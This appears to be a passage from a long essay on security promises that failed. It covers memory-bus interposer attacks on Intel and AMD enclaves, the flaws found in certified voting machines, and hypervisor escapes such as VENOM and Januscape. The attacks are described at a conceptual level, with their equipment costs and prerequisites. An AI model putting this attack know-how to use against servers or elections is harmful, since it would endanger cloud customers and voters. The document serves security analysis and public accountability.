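Another group, led from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, published two attacks that only observed the traffic between processor and memory. WireTap appeared on 30 September 2025 and TEE.fail on 28 October. Both depended on Intel's decision to use encryption that always turns the same data into the same ciphertext. An observer can therefore tell when data repeats without decrypting it, and can eventually learn enough to reconstruct a key. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this property as a major root cause of both TEE.fail and Battering RAM, and notes that the older PC version of SGX resisted such attacks.

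In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that the processor had no way to confirm that a write to memory had taken effect. The processor could confirm that data was encrypted but not that it was current. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes the attack as the first interposer attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, where earlier ones had only read data. An optional, stronger TDX mode blocked part of the attack, but an attacker could still forge the attestation of a machine they had started themselves.

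All four attacks require brief physical access and control of the server's system software. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Products affected | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | $50 | SGX and SEV-SNP on DDR4 servers | Reading and altering protected memory |
| WireTap (2025) | About $1,000 | SGX on DDR4 servers | An SGX attestation key, in under 45 minutes |
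| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP on DDR5 servers; indirectly, Nvidia's protected graphics processors | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop (2026) | $159 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP on DDR5 servers | Control of memory protected by TDX, and forged attestation |

Companies had relied on these attacks being expensive. Earlier work had estimated that listening to a memory bus would cost about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues did it for less than $1,000 with second-hand equipment, tweezers and simple soldering irons. As with Estonia's identity cards, the estimated cost of an attack was far too high, this time by a factor of at least 170.

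Updates cannot fix the underlying weakness. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that new microcode could not change how existing processors encrypt memory. Servers already in use will therefore remain exposed to this kind of attack until their owners replace them.

### Why one stolen key affects other machines

If an attacker extracts a disk-encryption key from one virtual machine, the damage is mostly limited to that machine's owner. Stealing an attestation key can also harm remote users, who rely on it to decide which computers to trust.

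An attacker who buys one server and extracts its attestation key can throw the server away and sign false reports that any other computer, even one with no enclave, is running the expected software in a genuine enclave. A user who has never dealt with the original server may find the signature valid and send private data. Revoking the key would stop this, but someone has to notice the theft first.

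*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, recounts that researchers in the TEE.fail tests forged a TDX report with nonsensical contents. The report still passed at Intel's highest trust level, "UpToDate". That label means that the machine has the latest patches, which was true of the machine whose key the researchers used. It does not show whether someone has tampered with the memory.

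Several products depended on the same key. Intel uses an SGX enclave to sign the attestation reports of TDX machines, so a break in server SGX also undermined TDX. Nvidia's protection for graphics processors relies on a protected virtual machine. Chuang and colleagues could present a valid Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own and run AI workloads without any enclave protection. In October 2026, Intel announced that it would drop SGX after Diamond Rapids, its next generation of server chips (Tom's Hardware, *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*). Later chips will need another way to sign TDX reports.

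A network is even more fragile when every machine holds the same secret. Secret Network, a blockchain platform for private contracts, shared one master key among all the machines that validated its transactions. Chuang and colleagues showed that an attacker could obtain the key by breaking into a single participant's enclave. Adding participants to such a network makes its secrets easier to steal, because attackers have more machines to target.

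Attestation can also fail when no key has leaked. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could divert a connection from a genuine enclave to a compromised machine without the user noticing. Designers had assumed that verifying the software also verified which machine the user was connected to. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion. The flaw affected the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages with AI.

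### The dispute over physical access

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the new research does not change its earlier statement that such physical attacks are "out of scope." After WireTap, Intel said its server encryption provides "limited confidentiality protection, and no integrity or anti-replay protection" against physical attackers, according to eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*. AMD also considers these attacks out of scope and planned no firmware updates for TEE.fail.

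The manufacturers have a reasonable case. They stated the exclusion years before the attacks, so they did not invent it to excuse a failure. Protecting a whole computer against someone who can open it is also hard. Rob Stubbs, commenting on Schneier's article, argued that such protection would require the anti-tamper mechanisms of specialised key-storage devices, and that enclaves are mainly useful for stopping malicious software and proving which code is running.

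Schneier considers physical access "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The cloud company owns the building and employs the people who replace memory modules, and a customer who trusted it completely would have much less reason to pay for an enclave. De Meulemeester and colleagues say the threat also includes contractors, tampering during delivery, and governments that compel access. They note that an attacker needs only one short visit to install their interposer and can do everything else through software.

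Both sides are right, but about different claims. Intel and AMD promised protection against a hostile operating system or hypervisor, and the bus attacks fall outside that promise. But people commonly describe confidential computing as protecting data "even from the cloud provider," which includes the provider's technicians. A customer who heard only that description was misled, whether or not anyone intended it.

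The companies that build on enclaves often promised more than the chipmakers did. Many blockchain networks let anyone join with a machine in any location if it passes attestation. The most likely attacker on such a network is the person with physical access to the machine, and the chipmakers' security guarantees excluded attacks by that person. Chuang and colleagues write that such projects often admitted that enclaves had a poor security record but argued that attacks needed a controlled laboratory and expensive equipment.

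In 2022, Phala Network published an article about earlier flaws in Intel's SGX chips, explaining "why Phala will not be affected by" them. Three years later, Chuang and colleagues broke the TDX guarantees for every application that used Phala's development kit, as well as those of BuilderNet, which processes millions of dollars a month for the Ethereum blockchain. They showed that a dishonest BuilderNet operator could profit from other people's transactions undetected. A company's assurance that operators cannot see or misuse its users' data is false within its scope if an operator with $1,000 of equipment can do so, even though the chipmaker's assurance was not false within its own scope.

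Meta has promised WhatsApp users that not even Meta can read the messages its AI system processes. If Meta's staff can physically reach the servers, that promise is broader than any Intel or AMD makes, and it depends on Meta's control of its own employees as well as on the chips.

### What enclaves still protect against

After TEE.fail, several blockchain projects began to require proof that a machine sits in a guarded data centre. Others accept only particular processors whose location they know. *TEE Anchor* proposes that the operator sign a statement for each machine. Intel has published a standard for similar statements, though the Ritual engineer noted in the essay that the tools were not yet available. The engineer also found that a TDX report from Google's cloud does not show that the machine is in a Google data centre, whereas Microsoft's equivalent does identify its cloud. These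 measures would stop someone from forging attestations with a server at home, but they require the customer to trust the operator again, which enclaves were meant to make unnecessary.

It may still be sensible to trust a large operator's physical security. The essay describes armed guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance at Google's data centres. A malicious employee would have to bring in an interposer, install it in the right server and avoid being seen. Enclaves also still help protect against remote intruders and other customers on the same server, as long as the operator installs updates. AMD, for example, blocked one family of software attacks by adding a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor. TEE.fail could still observe the same data on the bus.

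Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, goes further than most critics. In a passage quoted in the essay, she calls the aim of removing the host from the circle of trust "a bad one" because no security layer has ever been bulletproof. She sees the purpose as making forced disclosure of customer data "technically too expensive". The essay's author finds this honest but doubts that it holds in every country. In 2023, the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. A cloud company under such an order could collect data before it enters an enclave or after it leaves.

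How much these weaknesses matter depends on what an attacker could gain. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) lists many of the known problems and still recommends enclaves for proving that researchers ran their analyses honestly. Few people would plant hardware in a data centre to fake a journal article, though someone might well do so to obtain a blockchain's master key.

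Researchers demonstrated all of these attacks on their own equipment or in agreed tests, and no victims are publicly known. But a real theft could be hard to detect. In one DDRop test, researchers copied a protected machine's memory and then restored its original state, and the machine kept running with its attestation unchanged.

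## What happened to certified voting machines?

Intel and AMD published the limits of their promises, so a careful customer could find them. American voters in the early 2000s heard that their state used certified voting machines, but they couldn't look up the limits of that certification because the test reports and the software were secret.

### How certification worked

The Federal Election Commission issued voluntary standards for computerised voting equipment in 1990. An association of state election directors chose private laboratories, known as independent testing authorities, to test systems against these standards. When a system met the standards, the laboratory certified it and kept a copy of its software, so that officials could later compare the copy with what a county was running. Some states and counties ran their own checks afterwards. The Congressional Research Service's *Election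 Reform and Electronic Voting Systems (DREs)*, a briefing from November 2003, notes that the standards had a chapter on security, which the commission expanded in 2002.

By then states were buying new machines in a hurry. After the disputed presidential election of 2000, Congress authorised $3.65 billion to replace punch-card and lever machines and improve elections in other ways. States spent much of the money on direct-recording electronic machines, or DREs, which are usually touchscreens. A DRE shows the voter a picture of the ballot but stores the vote in its own memory, where nobody can see it being recorded. Most DREs then kept no independent record for a recount. Congress also created a federal commission to take over certification, but its members took office late, and states kept buying machines under the old arrangements.

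The laboratories mostly checked that a system worked and that voters, including disabled voters, could use it. Balzarotti, Banks and colleagues write in *An Experience in Testing the Security of Real-world Electronic Voting Systems* that nobody did substantial security testing for flaws that could affect several components at once. The standards listed properties to verify without explaining how to verify them. The vendors paid for the tests, and the results stayed private. Some code never got a thorough review. Wagner, Jefferson and Bishop (2006) examined some of this code for California in *Security Analysis of the Diebold AccuBasic Interpreter*. The code consisted of small programs that ran on machines made by Diebold.

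### Diebold and the Johns Hopkins study

Diebold was the second-largest vendor, with voting systems in 37 states. Georgia used Diebold's AccuVote-TS touchscreens in the 2002 election, and Maryland planned to spend $55.6 million on them. Kathy Rogers, who directed election administration for Georgia's Secretary of State, told The Washington Times (2003) that she had "the utmost confidence" in the system.

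In early 2003 the activist Bev Harris found Diebold's software on a website open to anyone. Four researchers, most of them at Johns Hopkins and Rice universities, studied the code for the voting terminal and published their results that July. The revised version, *Analysis of an Electronic Voting System* (Kohno, Stubblefield and colleagues, 2004), describes about 50,000 lines of code from April 2002. The researchers did not have the software for the central server that added up the votes.

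The terminal did not cryptographically check that a voter's smartcard was genuine, so a voter could make extra cards and vote repeatedly without leaving a trace. It also sent results to headquarters without protecting them from alteration on the way. Poll workers could change votes and work out who had cast them. Kohno and colleagues called the system "far below even the most minimal security standards applicable in other contexts" and unsuitable for a general election.

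Within days, Diebold objected in its *Technical Response To The Johns Hopkins Study* (2003) that the researchers had run an older version of the software on an ordinary computer with an internet connection, which a real terminal does not have. Diebold said that results sent by modem were unofficial and that the official ones travelled on a memory card locked inside the machine. It also said that independent laboratories had tested the software, and that anyone who planted malicious code would need help from programmers, testers, observers and poll workers.

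In August the company also attacked the study's independence. Diebold's *Response To JHU Prof's Disclosure With VoteHere* (2003) said that one of the researchers, Avi Rubin, had held a financial interest in a competitor and sat on its advisory board. Rubin had disclosed this, but only after the study came out. His ties to the competitor were a fair reason to want a second opinion, and several states soon paid for one.

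### What Maryland's reviewers found

Maryland's governor, Robert Ehrlich, suspended the purchase and had the contractor SAIC spend three weeks examining the machines and the state's procedures. SAIC's *Risk Assessment Report Diebold AccuVote-TS Voting System and Processes* (2003) made many of the same observations about the code as the researchers, but found that they did not fully understand how Maryland ran elections and that the state's procedures reduced or eliminated many of the weaknesses. SAIC still rated the system as a whole "at high risk of compromise".

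The SAIC report's more favourable findings depended on keeping the system off every network. But the election board's central server was connected to the board's internal network, and Nextgov's *Md. to buy controversial Diebolds* (2003) reported that this network was connected to the internet. Diebold had told the public that officials programmed its terminals from "an isolated server". SAIC also found that the board did not require anyone to review the machines' logs, gave no security training, and relied on Diebold to load the certified version of the software. Much of the report is blacked out. Princeton CITP's *Diebold Voting Machines "At High Risk of Compromise"* cites a Washington Post count of 328 weaknesses, 26 of them critical.

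Governor Ehrlich approved the purchase. His press release, reproduced in Scoop's *Diebold Moves Forward with Maryland Installation* (2003), called SAIC's work "a positive independent review" and promised voters "one of the safest election environments in the nation". The release did not mention the high-risk rating. Maryland adopted 12 of SAIC's 17 recommendations, and Diebold added encryption for results, PINs for officials and changeable codes for the smartcards.

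Two more state reviews supported the original study. Compuware examined the machines for Ohio, and in January 2004 the company RABA tested Maryland's in a mock election. According to Kohno and colleagues, RABA's team altered smartcards to let a voter vote more than once and tricked voters into choosing the wrong candidate.

### The "older version" defence

Diebold was right that the first study used old code. In 2006 a Princeton team obtained an AccuVote-TS and wrote a virus that moved votes between candidates and spread from machine to machine on memory cards. Diebold again objected that the software was outdated, this time by two generations. The researchers answered in Princeton CITP's *Refuting Diebold's Response* that voters had used that version in national elections, when Diebold was calling it perfectly secure.

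Florida's government had newer versions examined in 2007. In *Are Patched Machines Really Fixed?*, Gardner, Bishop and Kohno followed individual flaws through several rounds of repair.

| Original flaw | Attempted repair | What remained in 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines accepted any correctly formatted voter card | A password on each card | A card would reveal its password to a device posing as a voting machine |
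| Results travelled without protection | Encryption, and later certificates to identify machines | The server confirmed that a voting machine was calling, but not which one |
| Machines installed new software without checking its origin | A digital signature on the software | The machine checked only part of the signature, so forgeries passed |

A later study reported that Diebold had finally corrected the signature check. Gardner and colleagues point out that the other problems also had well-known solutions. The table is a strong reason to distrust the defence that a newer version exists, unless someone independent has examined that version as a whole.

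### California tests three systems

In 2007, California's Secretary of State, Debra Bowen, ordered a "top-to-bottom" review of voting systems that the state had already certified. In *Risks of E-voting*, computer scientists Bishop and Wagner (2007) explain that vendors had often refused independent reviews by claiming that their code was confidential. Bowen asked Bishop and Wagner to recruit teams and gave them access.

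Eight voting systems were due for review. Vendors held back four because no California county would use them after 2007. The vendor ES&S submitted a fifth too late, and only Los Angeles County used it. That left the systems made by Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. According to the University of California, Santa Barbara, whose team attacked the Sequoia machines, these three systems served 43 of the state's 58 counties and 9 million registered voters.

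For each system, one team read the source code, another read the documentation, including earlier laboratory reports, and a "red team" tried to break into real machines. A separate group tested accessibility. Blaze, Cordero and colleagues received more than 800,000 lines of Sequoia code on 7 June and had to finish their review by 20 July. They could not read it line by line, and their report, *Source Code Review of the Sequoia Voting System* (2007), warns that they would probably have missed a deliberately hidden back door. Bishop named lack of time as the study's major problem, in a passage Schneier quotes in *More on the California Voting Machine Review*.

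All three systems failed. Bishop (2007), in *Overview of Red Team Reports*, wrote that the red teams had shown they could compromise each one if no procedures stood in their way. The code reviewers explained why:

- Diebold's software had serious design flaws and did "not provide sufficient security to guarantee a trustworthy election", in a conclusion quoted by Rubin (2007), in *California source code study results*.
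- Many of the attacks on Hart's system would be extremely hard to detect or correct, according to the reviewers' summary, which Rubin also quoted.
- Sequoia had no reliable way to detect tampering with election results in transit or with software updates. Its cryptography failed in every case that Blaze and colleagues examined. Machines sold to different places apparently shared the same secret keys, so anyone who obtained a machine elsewhere could learn the keys that protected California's elections.

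In *California voting systems code review now released*, Blaze (2007) was struck by how ordinary the mistakes were and "at a loss to explain" how the systems had passed certification. CTVotersCount's *University of California Red Team Reports to the Secretary of State* records that the Diebold red team described its own findings as "a minimal set of vulnerabilities".

On 3 August Bowen withdrew approval from all three systems and immediately reapproved them with conditions, which Government Technology's *California Decertifies Voting Machines, Conditions Applied for Use* lists. Counties could use Diebold and Sequoia touchscreens only for early voting and, on election day, for disabled voters, with one machine per polling place. Officials had to hand-count every vote cast on them. Hart's touchscreens and all three vendors' optical scanners, which read paper ballots, could stay in wider use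 with tighter security and more auditing. Counties also had to reinstall the software and stop using modems and wireless connections.

Bowen called voters and counties "the victims of a federal certification process" that had not done its job. At least two-thirds of Californian voters had used paper ballots at the previous election, which limited the disruption from the restrictions. Los Angeles was allowed to use its system again in January 2008, with conditions, after a separate review.

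### Ohio finds more flaws in the same systems

Ohio's Secretary of State, Jennifer Brunner, commissioned a similar review called EVEREST, which reported in December 2007. It covered systems from Hart, ES&S and Diebold, which had renamed its voting business Premier. Balzarotti and colleagues, who had attacked Sequoia's system in California, also found major vulnerabilities in the ES&S system. The review recommended decertifying Ohio's systems.

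In *Systemic Issues in the Hart InterCivic and Premier Voting Systems*, Butler, Enck and colleagues studied versions of the two systems similar to those California had just examined. In nine weeks, they confirmed the known flaws, then found 27 new ones in Hart's system and doubled the number publicly known in Premier's. They were finding flaws faster at the end than at the beginning. Some dangerous functions in Hart's system were intended but undocumented features, including one that could make a voting machine cast ballots automatically.

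If a second expert team can find this much so soon after the first, neither team's list of flaws is close to complete. So a vendor that fixes everything in a review's report has not shown that its machine is secure.

### Can procedures protect a flawed machine?

A common answer from election officials and vendors to all these studies was that the researchers had tested machines and not elections. A real polling place has locks, seals, observers and poll workers, and officials test the machines before and after voting. Minnesota's Secretary of State, Mary Kiffmeyer, made this objection to the Johns Hopkins study in 2003. Michelle Shafer of Sequoia made it again in 2007, when she told Nextgov, in *Voting under a cloud of suspicion*, that California's teams had received "unfettered access" to materials and source code.

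The objection has merit, because an attack that takes a few private minutes with an opened machine is much harder in a crowded hall. SAIC examined procedures and found that they helped. Blaze and colleagues accepted that whether their attacks were practical depended heavily on each county's controls, which they had not studied. The California results show that the machines' own defences failed, but not how likely it was that someone could have stolen an election.

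Blaze replied that the red teams had succeeded because the built-in security mechanisms did not work, not because the teams had cheated. The reviewers also doubted that procedures could make up for this. Many of Sequoia's seals and routines seemed to rely on the software being much more secure than it was. Butler and colleagues thought that safety now depended on every polling place following physical procedures correctly every time. Gardner and colleagues noted that machines often sat unattended in polling places the night before an election, and that the same key opened tens of thousands of them.

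SAIC's review of Maryland is the best evidence on this dispute because it examined procedures as officials practised them. Those procedures removed some risks but left a central server connected to a network, when everyone had assumed there was no such connection. Anyone who defends a flawed machine by pointing to procedures is making a second security claim, which needs its own evidence.

Diebold and state officials told the public that the machines were secure and published no limits on that claim, so it was false as stated. Maryland's server, as deployed, also differed from the system its maker had described. The laboratories' certificates are harder to judge because their reports were secret. The certificates may have been accurate about what the laboratories tested, but the laboratories tested very little of what voters cared about.

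### Switzerland opens its code

Internet voting is harder to protect with seals and observers. In Estonia, flawed identity cards put voters' keys, and therefore the internet voting system, at risk. In Switzerland, the flaw was in the voting software itself, which the Spanish company Scytl had developed for Swiss Post.

Swiss rules required a voting system meant for the whole electorate to offer "universal verifiability", meaning that anyone could detect altered votes by checking the published mathematical proofs. After outside auditors had done certification work, Swiss Post published the code in February 2019 and invited hackers to attack the system for rewards.

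Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague announced a serious flaw on 12 March, about five weeks after the code came out. Other researchers found it independently. The system shuffled encrypted votes to hide who had cast them, and the servers had to prove that they had changed none. The proof was reliable only if nobody knew certain secret numbers behind it, and the software did not ensure this. An insider who knew the numbers could change votes and still produce a proof that passed.

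Swiss Post said an attacker would need to control its protected computers and have help from several insiders. But universal verifiability is supposed to expose dishonest insiders, so the assurance of verifiability was false in a case it was meant to cover. Swiss Post also admitted that the error had been discovered in 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it.

Later that month the researchers found a flaw that also affected an older version, which four cantons were already using. Swiss Post suspended that version before the May vote. The Federal Chancellery, which oversees federal votes, said it had no indication that anyone had manipulated earlier votes. Swiss Post took over the software from Scytl, kept the code public and continued to pay for reported flaws. Trials resumed in 2023, with a cap on the share of the electorate that could take part.

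### Dominion's ImageCast X

Dominion's ImageCast X, which Georgia adopted statewide in 2020, is a touchscreen that prints a paper ballot. In Georgia, the ballot shows the voter's choices as text and as a QR code, and the scanner counts the code. Dominion's system had federal certification. During a lawsuit over Georgia's elections, a court allowed the computer scientists J. Alex Halderman and Drew Springall to examine a machine for 12 weeks.

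CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, confirmed their main findings in an advisory of 3 June 2022. It listed nine vulnerabilities, some of which could let an attacker install malicious software. Exploiting them would require physical access to a machine, access to the county's election management system, or the ability to alter files before officials loaded them. CISA advised officials to install updates, protect and test the machines, and audit the human-readable text on the ballots. It had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws in an election.

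The dispute over procedures then resumed. MITRE, a research organisation hired by Dominion, judged the attacks "operationally infeasible" on the assumption that officials strictly controlled access to the equipment. More than two dozen computer scientists and security experts asked MITRE to withdraw this conclusion. The assumption had already failed in January 2021, when outsiders entered the election office in Coffee County, Georgia, and copied the state's voting software.

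Dominion produced an updated version, which received federal certification in 2023, but Georgia decided not to install it before the 2024 election. A 2024 state law set July 2026 as the deadline to stop counting votes from QR codes. In 2025 the judge in the lawsuit ruled that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue. That same year, a new owner bought Dominion and renamed it Liberty Vote.

### Flaws, altered elections and paper

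None of these demonstrations is evidence that anyone altered an election. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2003 that there were "no demonstrated cases of computer tampering in public elections". After the 2020 presidential election, federal, state and industry officials said jointly that they had no evidence that any voting system had changed votes, lost votes or been compromised.

The comfort such statements give depends on what investigators could check. In November 2020, Georgia's officials counted about five million paper ballots by hand and confirmed the winner, which is strong evidence that the outcome was correct, whatever flaws the machines had. Nobody could have done the same for Georgia's 2002 election, because its touchscreens left no paper ballots.

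Two accidental failures show the difference paper ballots make. In a 2006 congressional race in Sarasota County, Florida, decided by 369 votes, 17,846 electronic ballots recorded no vote for either candidate. Without paper ballots, officials could not check what those voters had wanted. In 2008, Premier's software silently dropped 197 paper ballots from the count in Humboldt County, California. Trachtenberg (2009), a member of the citizens' project that discovered the error, reports that the state's investigation confirmed it. The California Secretary of State withdrew approval of that version of the software and sponsored a bill to require vendors to report the flaws they find.

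A paper record helps only if someone compares it with the electronic result. In a risk-limiting audit, officials draw ballots at random and read them by hand until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If the evidence stays weak, they do a full hand count. With a risk limit of 5%, an audit has at most a 5% chance of letting a wrong result stand. A few hundred ballots are often enough when the winner led by ten points, but a close race needs many more.

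An audit also depends on the paper record matching what the voter chose. Blaze and colleagues warned that tampered software could make Sequoia's machines print incorrect paper trails, and voters may not notice the errors. In a mock election described in a 2020 paper, University of Michigan researchers had the machines print one wrong choice on each ballot, and only about 7% of participants told a poll worker. Hand-marked ballots avoid this problem.

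Voting machines remained vulnerable long after the 2007 reviews. The DEF CON Voting Village (2019), an event where hackers examine voting equipment, reported that hardware then in use in the United States could still be attacked, and urged a move to paper. By the 2024 election, more than 95% of American votes had a paper record. Federal standards adopted in 2021 go further and require "software independence", which means that an undetected software fault must not be able to cause an undetectable change in the result. The first system certified under these standards, made by Hart, was not approved until 2025, so most voters in 2026 were still using machines approved under older rules.

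## What happened to hypervisors?

A hypervisor lets one physical computer, the host, run several virtual machines, called guests, each with its own operating system. Its main security purpose is to stop code inside a guest from reading or changing anything outside it. This section is about "escapes", in which an attacker who controls a guest breaks through to the host. Enclaves such as SEV-SNP are meant to address the opposite threat, a hostile hypervisor attacking a guest.

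Cloud companies rent guests on the same server to unrelated customers, most of whom have full administrator rights inside their own guest. A provider must therefore assume that some guests are hostile. Many providers also depend on the same hypervisor, KVM, which is part of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). Felix Wilhelm of Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown flaws, wrote in 2021 that almost all large providers except Microsoft's Azure used it.

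### Why isolation is difficult

A guest's operating system needs a disk, a network card and a screen. The hypervisor has to imitate these devices in software, and that software must safely handle anything a hostile guest sends it. KVM leaves most of this work to a separate program, often QEMU. Wilhelm reviewed the public record and found that the large majority of disclosed flaws, and all the available exploits, affected QEMU rather than KVM itself. Such flaws still turn up. Zero Day Initiative's *QEMU calc_image_hostmem Integer Overflow Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2026) describes one in QEMU's virtual graphics device that let a guest run code on the host.

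Memory is the other main difficulty. Each guest uses memory addresses as if it had the whole computer to itself, so the host needs tables that translate those addresses into real locations. The host has to keep these tables correct while guests start, stop and rearrange their memory. If KVM keeps using a table after releasing the memory that held it, other data can take its place, and the guest may then reach memory that isn't its own.

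Modern processors do most of this translation themselves. Nested virtualization, in which a guest runs its own virtual machines, adds another layer and brings older, more complicated code back into use. KVM allows nesting by default on both Intel and AMD processors.

An operator can confine QEMU so that an attacker who takes it over faces another barrier. KVM can't be confined this way because it runs in the host's kernel, and an attacker who can run code there already controls the computer.

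### What vendors and cloud companies promised

In 2012, Germany's BSI certified Red Hat Enterprise Linux 6 with KVM at EAL4+, and the Canadian scheme certified VMware's vSphere 5.0 at the same level. EAL4 covers resistance to an "enhanced-basic" attacker. Someone who can spend months looking for an unknown flaw in a hypervisor is far more capable than that, so these certificates are little evidence that the products could withstand the attackers a large cloud company has to worry about.

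Cloud companies vary in how much security they promise. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, stated in *CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881* (2025) that it does not consider containers a security boundary or use them to separate customers. Containers are a lighter form of isolation in which programs share one kernel. The statement is useful because customers can learn from it which barrier they are not relying on.

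AWS developed Firecracker for that job. It is a smaller alternative to QEMU, written in Rust, a programming language that prevents most of the memory errors found in older programs. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) calls Firecracker "purpose-built" for secure services shared by many customers and says that a companion program, the jailer, provides a second line of defence if someone escapes. The same bulletin announced a flaw in the jailer. Later in 2026, Anthropic reported a flaw in Firecracker itself. According to AWS (2026), this flaw affected versions 1.13.0 to 1.14.3 and 1.15.0, but only with an optional setting enabled, and no AWS service was vulnerable.

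Google's *Virtual Escape; Real Reward* (2024) was less specific, describing KVM as "a robust hypervisor with over 15 years of open-source development". It also offered to pay people to break KVM, which is better evidence that Google took security seriously than calling KVM "robust".

### VENOM and the limits of confinement

In May 2015 the security company CrowdStrike announced VENOM, a flaw in QEMU's virtual floppy-disk controller. The code, which dated from 2004, did not stop a guest from sending the controller more data than it had room for. Most cloud customers probably had no use for a floppy drive, but turning off the virtual one did not always help, because a separate bug could leave the controller's code active.

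DigitalOcean's *Update on CVE-2015-3456, aka the VENOM Security Vulnerability* (2015) told its cloud customers that the company's newest hosts confined QEMU in a way that "would prevent a would-be attacker from accessing the host system". Nobody has publicly shown that this claim was wrong about VENOM. But the protection applied to attacks through QEMU, so customers could not infer that KVM was equally well protected.

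In 2021, Wilhelm published a flaw in KVM's support for nested virtual machines on AMD processors. KVM checked settings supplied by a guest but did not ensure that they stayed the same until it used them. To Wilhelm's knowledge, this was the first public account of a KVM escape that did not need a flaw in a program such as QEMU. Turning the flaw into a working escape took several weeks. The flaw had been exploitable for only about five months, so most companies were still running older, unaffected kernels.

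### VMware's flaws reach real victims

On 4 March 2025, VMware's owner, Broadcom, patched three flaws in its virtualization products and said it had information suggesting that attackers were already using them. Together, the flaws let someone with administrator rights in a guest virtual machine take control of a host running ESXi, VMware's hypervisor for servers. One involved the same kind of assumption as the 2021 KVM flaw, that a value would not change between being checked and being used.

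In January 2026 the security company Huntress described a break-in from the previous month in which the attackers' tools appeared to use these flaws. Dates in the tools suggested that someone had been developing them in February 2024, more than a year before Broadcom's patch. If so, even ESXi customers who installed updates promptly were exposed during that year and had no way of knowing it.

Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* for July 2026 list another group of critical vulnerabilities in VMware's ESXi and its management software, with no known workarounds.

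### Januscape and Zapscape

Security researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed Januscape, a flaw in the KVM hypervisor, on 6 July 2026. Paganini (2026) reports in *Januscape* that the flaw had been in Linux since August 2010 and was the first publicly documented KVM escape to work on both Intel and AMD processors. KVM relied on its records of a guest's memory still matching after the guest changed its own tables. When they did not match, KVM could keep using memory it had already released.

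When Google called KVM robust and mentioned its 15 years of development, the Januscape flaw was almost 14 years old. Long use is good evidence about heavily used code, but Januscape was in the older memory code that most ordinary virtual machines skip, though anyone who could use nested virtualization could still reach it. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said in SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape* that this optional code had received minimal review.

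According to University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw*, an attack requires administrator rights in the guest, which cloud customers commonly have, and a host that offers nesting. The public demonstration only crashed the host. According to a notice from the research-computing group OSG (2026), Kim said that another version could run code on the host but did not release it. UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* (2026) reported no known real-world attacks two days after disclosure, and Google Cloud found no evidence of any against its customers.

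How soon users were protected depended on who ran their hypervisor. Google patched its hosts while they were running, so its customers did not have to restart anything. *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (Arnold, 2026) listed seven affected Ubuntu releases, from 14.04 to 26.04, and a fix was still pending for all of them five days after disclosure. In the meantime, Ubuntu users could protect themselves by turning nesting off. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7 already had nesting off by default and offered it only as a preview, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359*.

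On 21 July, Linux developers merged a fix for Zapscape, another flaw Kim found in the same area of KVM. The CyberSec Guru's *Zapscape* traces the flaw to a change made on 8 July 2020. To exploit it, an attacker again needed control of the guest's kernel and access to nesting. On Intel hosts, the attack also required a particular memory configuration. Google announced on 7 August that it had already protected its hosts and had seen no attacks. VirtFusion's *Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561)* groups the two flaws with ITScape, another of Kim's 2026 escapes, which affects computers with Arm processors.

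### Two more escapes in the autumn

The next KVM flaw came from a 2022 security fix. The patch repaired a different problem with nesting on AMD processors but failed to reset a pointer to one of the memory tables. Oren Yomtov of Terra Security found the mistake in 2026. *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that researchers used the flaw to read about 127 gigabytes of a DigitalOcean host's memory from their own guest. On a shared server, that memory can include other customers' data. The researchers also succeeded in changing memory, which they tested on a separate server that nobody else was using.

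DigitalOcean's old precaution of confining QEMU could not have stopped this, because the flaw was in KVM. After the demonstration, experts disagreed about how serious the flaw was. The Linux kernel's security team scored it 8.8 out of 10, while Red Hat gave it a preliminary score of 5.6 because it judged that an attacker could only disrupt the host. That judgment is hard to defend, since the attack also read memory.

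PwnEscape, a Linux kernel vulnerability published in October, allowed a well-built barrier to be bypassed through the software beneath it. Vercel (2026) had invited hackers to attack its service for running customers' code, which gives each customer a separate Firecracker virtual machine. Paulos Yibelo of pwn.ai found that the host's networking code trusted certain information in packets from a guest. According to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026), each packet could leak about 32 bytes of the host's memory on Vercel's live service. Yibelo crashed a host and took control of one only in the laboratory. Vercel said that nobody in the contest had shown access to a customer's files or secrets.

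| Escape | Affected software | Age of flaw at disclosure | What the attacker needed | Known real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VENOM (2015) | QEMU from 2004 onwards, used with KVM and another hypervisor, Xen | About 11 years | Administrator rights in the guest | None |
| KVM flaw (2021) | Linux 5.10 to test versions of 5.12 | About 5 months from becoming exploitable to discovery | AMD host with nesting | None |
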